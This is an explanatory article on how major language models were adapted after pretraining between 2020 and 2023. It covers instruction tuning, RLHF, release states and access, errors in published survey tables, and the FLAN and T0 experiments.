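# How major language models were adapted after pretraining, 2020 to 2023

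## What is done to a language model after pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers build one in stages. The first and usually the largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Most developers then train the base model further so that, for instance, it answers a question instead of adding more text of the same kind. Adaptation means any training after pretraining that changes how a model responds. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses "post-training" for much the same thing.

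Between 2020 and 2023, developers released some models that had only been pretrained, some that had also learned to follow instructions, and some that had also been trained on human preferences. Two models with nearly the same name could therefore behave very differently. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, is a convenient starting point because it was a base model.

### Predicting the next token

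A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one. During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output, so that the network assigns a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer.

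Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight networks in this way, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They use the name GPT-3 on its own for the largest. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from a smaller web collection, two book collections and English-language Wikipedia. The researchers drew more often on the sources they thought better, so training passed over Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

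A base model continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt, and nothing in pretraining marks a question as something to answer. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a later and much stronger base model than GPT-3, with a prompt that breaks off just before the name of the US president in 2006. The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with what looks like scraps from several web pages, including the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and a note on the calendar for 2009. A base model stops only when it produces a special token that marks the end of a text or when it runs out of room, according to the book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

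### Steering by example

People usually get useful work out of a base model by writing the beginning of a document whose likely continuation is the answer. To translate a sentence into French, for example, a user can write several other English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then the sentence to be translated. The most probable next text is that sentence in French.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on what they call in-context learning, in which the model is given a task through its prompt and its weights stay the same. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained an instruction and no examples. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as fitted into the model's context window (the 2,048 tokens it could take into account at once), typically 10 to 100. The examples affected only the response to that prompt. Fine-tuning,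 by contrast, changes the weights, and the researchers left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work.

The LAMBADA test shows how examples in a prompt affect a base model. It asks for the last word of a passage, but a base model cannot tell that the next word should end the passage, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 found the right word 76.2% of the time from the passage alone, and 86.4% of the time when the prompt first showed several fill-in-the-blank passages with their missing words. A single example was worse than none, at 72.5%, perhaps because the model needs several to pick up the pattern.

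The gains from examples varied widely between tests. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions it rose from 14.4% to 41.5%, which Brown and colleagues thought might be because the style of the questions and answers was unfamiliar from pretraining. On Natural Questions, even the few-shot score of 29.9% was below the 36.6% of a far smaller model fine-tuned for the task. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it learned during pretraining. The LAMBADA result suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from showing the model what form of answer the user wants.

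With in-context learning, the user must find good examples and send them again with every request. Adaptation shifts that work to the developer, who trains the expected behaviour into the weights once.

### One instruction, three responses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference by printing responses from GPT-3 and its successor, InstructGPT, to the same prompts. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and human preferences. One prompt asks for a shopping list and then gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini, which breaks off after the cook sprinkles on the last of the cheese.

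| State of the model | Response | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (GPT-3 175B) | The next step of the recipe: bake for 20 to 25 minutes, until the zucchini is tender. No list. | Real output, shortened |
| After instruction tuning | Zucchini, beef, onion, mushrooms, peppers, cheese, ketchup, salt, pepper. | Illustration |
| After RLHF (InstructGPT 175B) | The baking step again, then a list of ten lines with amounts, among them eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. | Real output, shortened |

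GPT-3's response is a sensible continuation of the recipe, since baking usually follows adding the cheese. The middle row is an illustration, because the paper's samples include no response from a model that had only the supervised stage of training. It is based on the list that a labeler hired by OpenAI wrote as an example answer. InstructGPT's list is fuller, but most of its amounts do not appear in the recipe, and it includes zucchini pulp as a separate purchase from the zucchini.

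A second prompt defines the word "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request, as if continuing a worksheet. InstructGPT wrote a sentence about a woman who happens upon a good job in marketing. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks and did not pick among the responses, so the samples are fair illustrations, but they don't measure how the models differ overall. The contrast can be smaller with recent models. According to the teaching material *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, base models have become more flexible as developers have improved the mix of training data.

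### The main kinds of adaptation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps training the model to predict the next token, but on example responses that somebody considers worth reproducing. The examples may all belong to one task, such as summarising news articles.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many pairs of an instruction and a good response. The pairs cover many kinds of tasks so that the model also learns to follow instructions that were not in its training data. People can write the pairs from scratch, or researchers can add instructions to existing datasets.

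All of this requires a good response to copy, and people often find it easier to judge a response than to write one. Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a judge preferred. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, for example, the judge read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better one.

A reward model turns people's preferences into a score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) built one from a language model that could already summarise, adding a component that outputs a single number. Once trained to predict which summary a person would prefer, the model could score summaries that no person had seen.

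Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses scores from a reward model to train the language model. The language model produces responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the scores only approximate human judgement, developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

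Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. A developer samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can then return that response to the user or use it as a training example in another round of supervised fine-tuning.

According to Lambert, the main difference is that instruction tuning trains the model token by token towards one given response, while RLHF works on whole responses and also pushes the model away from poor ones. Developers typically do the supervised stage, instruction tuning, first because reinforcement learning needs a model that already produces passable answers. Adaptation can take much less compute and data than pretraining. OpenAI reported in its announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that adapting InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

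### Checkpoints, weights and APIs

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. Developers save checkpoints during training and at the end of each stage, so one model name often covers several. InstructGPT, for example, came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues also compared these with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and versions trained with a slightly different form of RLHF.

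The research institute Ai2 publishes models from intermediate stages of training. *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists separate downloads of its 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after a later round of training on preference data, and after the last stage, along with the reward model. Outsiders can give the same prompt to the model from each stage and see what changed. A claim about "Tülu 3" that does not specify a checkpoint may be true of only some of them.

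Tülu 3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. They can then run the model on their own machines, examine its inner workings, train it further and keep a copy that nobody else can alter. The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold its training data.

A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders reach it, if at all, through a product or an application programming interface (API). With an API, a customer's program sends text to the model and receives text back. The developer can set conditions, cut off a customer or replace the model while keeping its name. Access can also take intermediate forms. The taxonomy in *Structured Access for Third Party Research* includes the ability to modify a model's internals and access to pretraining datasets and training snapshots. Permission to send prompts does not include any of these. Some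 APIs also let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights.

### How OpenAI released GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 but did not release the model's weights, according to the entry *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* in Epoch AI's database of models. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced an API for models from the GPT-3 family, which it described as a "text in, text out" interface. Users would "program" it by showing it a few examples, which made in-context learning the ordinary way to use the product. OpenAI also mentioned training on a customer's own examples, or on human feedback, for particular tasks.

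OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the models. The income would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations other than big companies could run them. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, but could not take back a model it had released. Access began as a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each product built on the API before it went live. By 22 September 2020, when it announced a licence for Microsoft to use GPT-3 in its own products, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access. It removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

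Customers chose among four engines, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI described davinci as the most capable and ada as the fastest, and said curie could do many of davinci's tasks for a tenth of the cost, according to documentation quoted in a reply on Microsoft's *GPT-3 models* page. EleutherAI, an open research group, noted that OpenAI had never officially stated how many parameters the engines had. It tried to infer the sizes by running the engines on standard tests and comparing their scores with those Brown and colleagues had published for models of known size. The scores matched closely on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage.

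| API engine | HellaSwag score | Closest model in the GPT-3 paper | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 43.6% |
| babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% |
| curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% |
| davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion | 78.9% |

EleutherAI called the result suggestive but not ironclad, which seems right. Similar scores make a similar size likely, but they cannot establish that davinci was the same checkpoint as the one in the paper, and EleutherAI itself suspected that OpenAI kept fine-tuning the models on its API. The classification of the four engines as base models relies on OpenAI's own statements. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would retire them, it called them "base GPT-3 models", and its documentation for a replacement, *davinci-002*, describes GPT base models as "not trained with instruction following".

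## Which models were released in which state?

OpenAI's four GPT-3 engines were base models, and nearly all competing large models were too for more than a year. Google presented FLAN, a large model with instruction tuning, in September 2021. OpenAI announced InstructGPT, which had both instruction tuning and RLHF, in January 2022. After that, developers released both base models and adapted models, and sometimes one developer released both on the same day.

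The table lists 21 models in order of release. Models with a "no" in both training columns are base models. Instruction tuning here includes supervised training on conversations, since a conversation is a series of requests and replies. The last column gives the kind of document in which the developer described the training.

| Model | Release | Developer | Weights available | Instruction tuning | RLHF | Developer's account |
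|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | May 2020 | OpenAI | No | No | No | Paper |
| FLAN 137B | Sep 2021 | Google | No | Yes | No | Paper |
| T0 | Oct 2021 | BigScience | Yes | Yes | No | Paper |
| InstructGPT 175B | Jan 2022 | OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Paper |
| text-davinci-002 | Mar 2022 | OpenAI | No | Yes (FeedME) | No | API documentation |
| PaLM 540B | Apr 2022 | Google | No | No | No | Paper |
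| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | On request | No | No | Paper |
| BLOOM | Jul 2022 | BigScience | Yes | No | No | Paper, model card |
| Flan-T5 | Oct 2022 | Google | Yes | Yes | No | Paper |
| BLOOMZ | Nov 2022 | BigScience | Yes | Yes | No | Paper |
| text-davinci-003 | Nov 2022 | OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | API documentation |
| ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Blog post |
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | Meta | To approved researchers | No | No | Paper |
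| Alpaca 7B | Mar 2023 | Stanford | Yes, as changes to LLaMA | Yes | No | Blog post |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Technical report |
| Claude | Mar 2023 | Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Model card for Claude 2 |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Google | No | Some versions | Not stated | Technical report, API documentation |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | Meta | Yes | No | No | Paper |
| Llama 2-Chat | Jul 2023 | Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paper |
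| Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | Mistral AI | Yes | No | No | Paper |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Sep 2023 | Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Paper |

BigScience was an international research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. FeedME is OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers gave the top rating.

Seven of these models were base models, seven had instruction tuning without RLHF, and six had both. PaLM 2 is a family whose members were in different states. At least some outsiders could download the weights of five of the base models and five of the models with instruction tuning alone. Among the six with RLHF, only Llama 2-Chat had downloadable weights. Before its release in July 2023, outsiders could study RLHF in these models only through the developer's product or API.

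The evidence is also uneven. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training in a long paper, but OpenAI gave only short documentation entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which many more people used. The entry for Claude relies on the model card that Anthropic published with Claude 2, four months after the first Claude came out. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) noted two PaLM 2 text models in Google's documentation, text-bison-001 and chat-bison-001, of which only the second was described as "fine-tuned for multi-turn conversations". Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) mentions human feedback among the general lessons of its research but does not describe RLHF on PaLM 2.

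A developer can disclose its methods but little about its data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten developers on how much they disclosed, gave PaLM 2 75% for methods and 20% for data, Claude 2 75% and 0%, and GPT-4 50% and 20%. BLOOMZ received 100% and 60%. A "yes" for a closed model therefore usually means that the developer named a technique but gave few details about the examples or the people who wrote them.

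### The base releases: PaLM, OPT and BLOOM

Three of the largest base models after GPT-3 came out within four months of each other in 2022. They were trained in similar ways, but access to them differed considerably.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 6,144 Google TPU v4 chips |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 180 billion | 992 Nvidia A100 chips |
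| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 384 Nvidia A100 chips, for 105 days |

The release details in this paragraph come from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). Google published a paper on PaLM but did not release the weights. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3, and put smaller OPT models online for anyone. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM under a licence that prohibited certain uses.

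PaLM, BLOOM and OPT each soon had an instruction-tuned version. Google presented Flan-PaLM in October 2022, followed by BigScience with BLOOMZ in November and Meta with OPT-IML in December. The extra training could be quick. Zhao and colleagues list 37 hours on 512 chips for Flan-PaLM. In a later paper, "PaLM" or "OPT" alone may therefore refer to either the original model or the tuned one, and the two respond quite differently to a plain instruction.

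Secondary accounts also misreport which models were publicly available. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists PaLM as an open-source model, alongside BERT, T5 and LLaMA, but nobody outside Google could download and run it. The mistake may have arisen because PaLM had a public paper.

### The best-known published table

Most people who want to know how a model was adapted look it up in a survey rather than in the developer's paper. The best-known table is in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, who were still updating it in March 2026. The table covers more than 50 models and has separate columns of ticks for instruction tuning and RLHF.

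According to its caption, Zhao and colleagues' table includes only models that have more than 10 billion parameters and a public paper on their technical details, and its "Release Time" is the date of that paper. Seven of the 21 models above are therefore missing. ChatGPT, Claude, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had no paper of their own, while Alpaca and the two Mistral models were too small. The survey discusses ChatGPT and the text-davinci models elsewhere, but the table omits the systems that most people had used by early 2023.

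The dates can also mislead. BLOOM is listed under November 2022, when its paper came out, although BigScience had released the model in July. Anyone who reads the column as release dates will wrongly place BLOOM after Flan-T5. InstructGPT is listed under March 2022, but the survey's text dates it to January.

The "LLaMA2" row has a more serious problem because it combines two sets of models that Meta released under that name. Llama 2 is a base model, while Llama 2-Chat had instruction tuning and RLHF. Zhao and colleagues tick both columns, which is correct only for Llama 2-Chat. Someone who relied on the row and downloaded Llama 2 70B would get a model with neither kind of training.

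Blank cells need care too, because two columns cannot capture every kind of adaptation. Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, has no tick in either column, yet Zhao and colleagues list GPT-3 as its base model and explain in their text that OpenAI fine-tuned it on a large amount of code from GitHub. A blank row can therefore mean a base model or a model whose later training fitted neither heading. The papers on WebGPT, LaMDA and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model describe substantial adaptation that the two columns miss.

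### WebGPT: a tick for RLHF

WebGPT was an OpenAI research system that answered questions with the help of a search engine. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-3 and gave it a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the page and replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer supported by the passages it had quoted.

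The researchers first collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce the commands in these demonstrations, a supervised method called behaviour cloning. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons of two answers to the same question and trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of them.

Nakano and colleagues then tried two ways of using the reward model: reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, and rejection sampling, which chose from up to 64 answers. People preferred the rejection-sampling answers to those of the behaviour-cloning model 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning answers to those of the same model 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggested that rejection sampling benefits from many attempts because the system can visit more websites and evaluate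 afterwards which visits were useful.

Combining the two methods brought no significant further gain, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of the three models they chose for evaluation. The best of these had 175 billion parameters and chose each answer from 64 candidates. Evaluators preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

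Zhao and colleagues tick reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for WebGPT and leave instruction tuning blank. The tick is fair to the project as a whole, which trained some versions with RLHF, but it does not fit the best model. Human preferences affected which of that model's answers a user would see, but its weights were fine-tuned only with supervised training. The blank is easier to defend, because learning to operate a browser is narrower than learning to follow instructions in general.

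### LaMDA: no ticks

LaMDA was Google's conversational model. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) use that name for the model with all of their fine-tuning and call the model before fine-tuning "PT". Zhao and colleagues, however, mark no adaptation for LaMDA.

That fine-tuning depended heavily on human judgements. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with a version of the model, and five other people rated whether each response was sensible, specific or interesting. Another 8,000 conversations, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, were rated for safety. The researchers trained the model to predict these ratings, so the same network could both write and assess responses. In use, it generated several candidates, discarded those with a low predicted safety score and returned the best of the rest, counting sensibleness three times as much as specificity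 or interestingness.

Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predicted ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data. They kept the 800,000 that scored well and fine-tuned the model to produce similar responses. In another 4,000 conversations, crowdworkers looked up the model's factual claims and rewrote its responses to match what they found. The model learned from these conversations to query a search tool and correct its own drafts.

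This was adaptation, though it was not RLHF or quite instruction tuning. It involved no reinforcement learning, crowdworkers rated responses one at a time instead of choosing between them, and the aim was good conversation. Fine-tuning raised safety at every model size, while larger versions of PT were hardly any safer than smaller ones. When the full model had the search tool, known sources supported 73.2% of its responses that made claims about the outside world.

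Renaming the LaMDA row "LaMDA-PT" would fix the error, because the blank cells would then be correct. Zhao and colleagues already use that name correctly for the base model in their FLAN row.

### Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model

Zhao and colleagues also list a model called "Anthropic", dated December 2021, with 52 billion parameters and no adaptation. The date and size match a model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) pretrained a series of models on 400 billion tokens and looked for simple ways to make the models behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

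"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" first describes in-context learning with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant. It then describes context distillation, in which a model is fine-tuned to assign, without the prompt, the same probabilities to each next token as the original model did with it. This moves the prompt's effect into the weights, so it counts as adaptation, though not as instruction tuning or RLHF.

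Askell and colleagues also trained models to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and described reinforcement learning as a later use for them. The blank under RLHF is therefore correct for this paper. Another catalogue, *Transformer models* (2023), has an entry for "Anthropic Assistant", with 10 million to 52 billion parameters. That entry draws on this paper and two later Anthropic papers, and it records RLHF. The catalogues differ because they describe different checkpoints from different stages of Anthropic's research. Neither entry is for Claude, which Anthropic released more than a year after the first paper.

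### The size of PaLM 2

Published figures for the size of PaLM 2 differ. Zhao and colleagues list it with 16 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining data. Google announced four sizes, Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, but TechCrunch reported at the launch that the company had given no parameter counts. A few days later CNBC reported 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, according to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*.

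A rough calculation helps to choose between them. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, an approximation that also appears in the survey by Zhao and colleagues. For the original PaLM, this comes to:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The survey's figures for PaLM 2 imply about 10²² training operations, less than 0.5% of PaLM's total. That is hard to believe for the main model in a family that Google presented as more capable than PaLM. CNBC's figures imply about 7 × 10²⁴, roughly three times PaLM's total, which is at least plausible for a successor. The survey's figures probably describe one of the test models in Google's technical report, which were trained with up to 10²² operations to find the best balance between model size and data. One of the smaller PaLM 2 models could still have had about 16 billion parameters, but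 that number should not be taken as the size of PaLM 2 as a whole.

### How the markings spread

Other researchers have reused Zhao and colleagues' table, including some of its faults. In *Spoken Language Intelligence of Large Language Models for Language Learning*, Peng, Nuchged and Gao (2023) tested 20 models on questions about phonetics and language learning. The table of models in their appendix has the same columns for instruction tuning and RLHF, and they note that it is "mainly adapted from" the survey. The LLaMA2 row again has ticks in both columns, although they specifically name LLaMA2-70B-Chat in their results.

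Peng and colleagues also added models that the original table lacks, and they classified two of them inconsistently. They mark Alpaca as instruction-tuned and Vicuna as having no adaptation, although both are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003, while Vicuna's developers used conversations that people had shared from a chatbot. According to the caption, the columns show whether a model had any later fine-tuning, so a definition of instruction tuning that excludes conversations would not explain the difference. The Vicuna row also lists LLaMA as the base model and the eight chips used for the training.

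Wang, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *History, Development, and Principles of Large Language Models*, use the same two columns and repeat the markings for WebGPT, LaMDA, Anthropic's model and Llama 2. They do not say where the markings came from. Both tables give LaMDA 768 billion pretraining tokens, whereas Thoppilan and colleagues describe a dataset of 2.81 trillion. The lower figure may count only the tokens used in training, but its appearance in both tables suggests copying, or at least a common source. Wang and colleagues also introduce errors of their own. They class Anthropic's model as an encoder-decoder, which has separate parts for reading input and writing output, while Askell and colleagues call it decoder-only. They give GPT-4 450 billion parameters, a number that OpenAI has never published.

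Another survey, *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (Naveed, Khan and colleagues, 2023), has a timeline that sorts models into just two kinds, pre-trained and instruction-tuned. This avoids marking RLHF for the wrong model, but it also means the timeline doesn't distinguish a model like Flan-T5 from one like InstructGPT.

Wrong labels matter most when researchers use them to explain a result. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on questions that psychologists have used to study human decisions. On questions about preferences, such as a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. The researchers conjecture that this is partly because such models rely more on RLHF. Their list of models labels "Llama 2 70B" as trained with RLHF, which is true of Llama 2-Chat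 but not of the base model. If they tested the base model, RLHF cannot explain any of its answers.

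## How does instruction tuning work?

FLAN, T0, Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ were instruction-tuned without RLHF, so they show what supervised training can do alone. Their developers followed much the same procedure. They collected existing labelled datasets, rewrote each item as an instruction and a response, and trained a base model on the mixture. They then tested the model on kinds of task left out of training, to see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general. Developers can also have another model write the examples, as Stanford did for Alpaca.

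### Turning a dataset into instructions

Many of these datasets test one narrow skill. In textual entailment, for instance, the model decides whether a passage supports a claim. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, gathered 62 public datasets for FLAN and sorted them into twelve clusters, including entailment, translation, summarisation and sentiment.

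A dataset item is usually a few fields and a label. A template adds the words that turn it into a request. The table shows this for one item from CommitmentBank, an entailment dataset.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Labelled item | Passage: a woman describes watching television while she rides an exercise bike, which she finds a chore. Claim: "she really enjoys it". Label: no. |
| Instruction | The passage, then "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?", then a list of the permitted answers: yes, no, impossible to say. |
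| Response | No |

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews also produced requests to write a review. The researchers listed the permitted answers because there are many ways to say "yes", and a model that spreads its probability over all of them may seem to favour "no".

FLAN's instructions are closer to what one would ask a person than prompts for base models are. The GPT-3 prompt for entailment, for example, combined the two statements with the words "question:" and "true, false, or neither? answer:" to resemble text that might appear in pretraining data. Base models handle instructions like FLAN's badly. When the researchers gave LaMDA-PT, the base model for FLAN, a short sentence about a dog running and asked for a French translation, it continued in English, with the dog running after a cat.

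The datasets also differ greatly in size, so the largest would dominate training if the developers simply pooled them. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and gave a dataset no extra weight for having more than 3,000.

### Training on the response

Let x be the instruction, including any passage, and let y be the response, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction:

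L = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Suppose that "No" is a single token and that the model gives it a probability of 0.2 after the question about the exercise bike. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but only the response counts toward the loss. In pretraining, the model would also learn to predict the prompt, such as a passage and a question about it. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained BLOOMZ this way in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. Given a request to translate "Je t'aime", the model learned to predict only "I love you".

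Researchers also adjusted the loss for response length. A translation may have hundreds of tokens and a multiple-choice answer only one, so long responses would otherwise have most of the influence on training. For BLOOMZ, the researchers divided the loss on each token by the length of its response, which gave every response the same weight.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the response in the dataset. The model therefore learns to reproduce that response even if it is wrong or clumsy. Assigning a high probability to an equally good answer with different wording does not reduce the loss.

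### FLAN and unseen tasks

A model trained on one entailment dataset will probably do better on another, so that improvement is weak evidence that it can follow a new kind of instruction. Wei and colleagues therefore counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset from the same task cluster. To test entailment, they left out all the entailment datasets, and also the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the published results for "FLAN" come from several checkpoints, each trained with different datasets left out.

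All of these models started from LaMDA-PT, which has 137 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt for either model, FLAN scored higher than GPT-3 175B on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that did best on a separate set of development items. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is more informative because only the tuning and the prompts differ. The FLAN scores below are averages over templates.

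| Test | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 39.6% | 39.0% | 47.7% |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. LaMDA-PT had five examples in its prompt for each test except TriviaQA, where it had ten.

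In the first three rows, tuning raised the score by about as much as a handful of examples did. Evidently, LaMDA-PT could already translate from French and answer trivia questions but lacked a clear sign of what the user wanted. On entailment, examples did not help LaMDA-PT at all, while tuning added about eight points. Instruction tuning can therefore do more than replace the examples in a prompt, though on many tests replacing them seems to have been most of its effect.

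Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already resemble pretraining. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the ending of a passage, FLAN scored 56.4% and its base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 57.0%. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions are largely redundant when the task is to finish a piece of text.

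Another experiment showed that practice on many tasks was not enough without instructions. The researchers trained one version on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labelled only with task and dataset names. Given natural instructions at test time, these versions averaged 37.3 and 46.6 over four held-out task clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

The training used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each), roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in LaMDA-PT's pretraining data. (Wei and colleagues first reported the pretraining total as 2.81 trillion and later corrected it.) The run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips.

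FLAN still failed at some simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

### Does tuning help only large models?

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five model sizes. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions.

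T0, published a month later, did not fit this pattern. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) started from T5-LM, a version of Google's T5 model. T5 had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and T5-LM was trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-token prediction. With 11 billion parameters, T0 was less than a tenth the size of FLAN.

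The researchers invited others to write prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The collection, called P3, had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The main rule was that a prompt should be grammatical and understandable to a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task. One prompt tells the model it is an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether two questions can be merged.

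Sanh and colleagues held out four kinds of task from training at once, so they could test a single model, T0, on all of them. T0 outperformed T5-LM on every held-out dataset and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. A smaller T0 with 3 billion parameters also benefited from the training.

"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization", the paper that introduced T0, offers two explanations for the conflict with FLAN. T0 was built on T5, which reads the input and writes the output with separate parts of the network, and T5's original pretraining on filling gaps in text may be a better preparation. T0's prompts were also more varied. FLAN hardly benefited from ten templates per dataset instead of one, whereas increasing T0's prompts from one per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets.

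The BLOOMZ results suggest that the first explanation is incomplete. Like LaMDA-PT, BLOOM has no separate encoder and learned by next-token prediction. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues found that tuning improved its results on held-out tasks even at 560 million parameters, and that the gap between tuned and untuned models widened with size. BLOOM without tuning scored close to chance on these tests, so tuning had little room to lower its scores. Still, Wei and colleagues' result is best read as a finding about their own models and data, and it does not establish a minimum size for instruction tuning.

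T0 was also less sensitive to wording. Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts for one entailment dataset on OpenAI's davinci engine. Brown and colleagues' published prompt scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But instructions could also hurt performance. T0's median score on HellaSwag was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' findings on tasks that involve finishing text.

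As with FLAN, it matters which version of T0 a result comes from. The T0+ and T0++ checkpoints were trained on progressively more datasets, including some used to test T0. A good score on one of those datasets is evidence of generalisation for T0 but not for T0++.

### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

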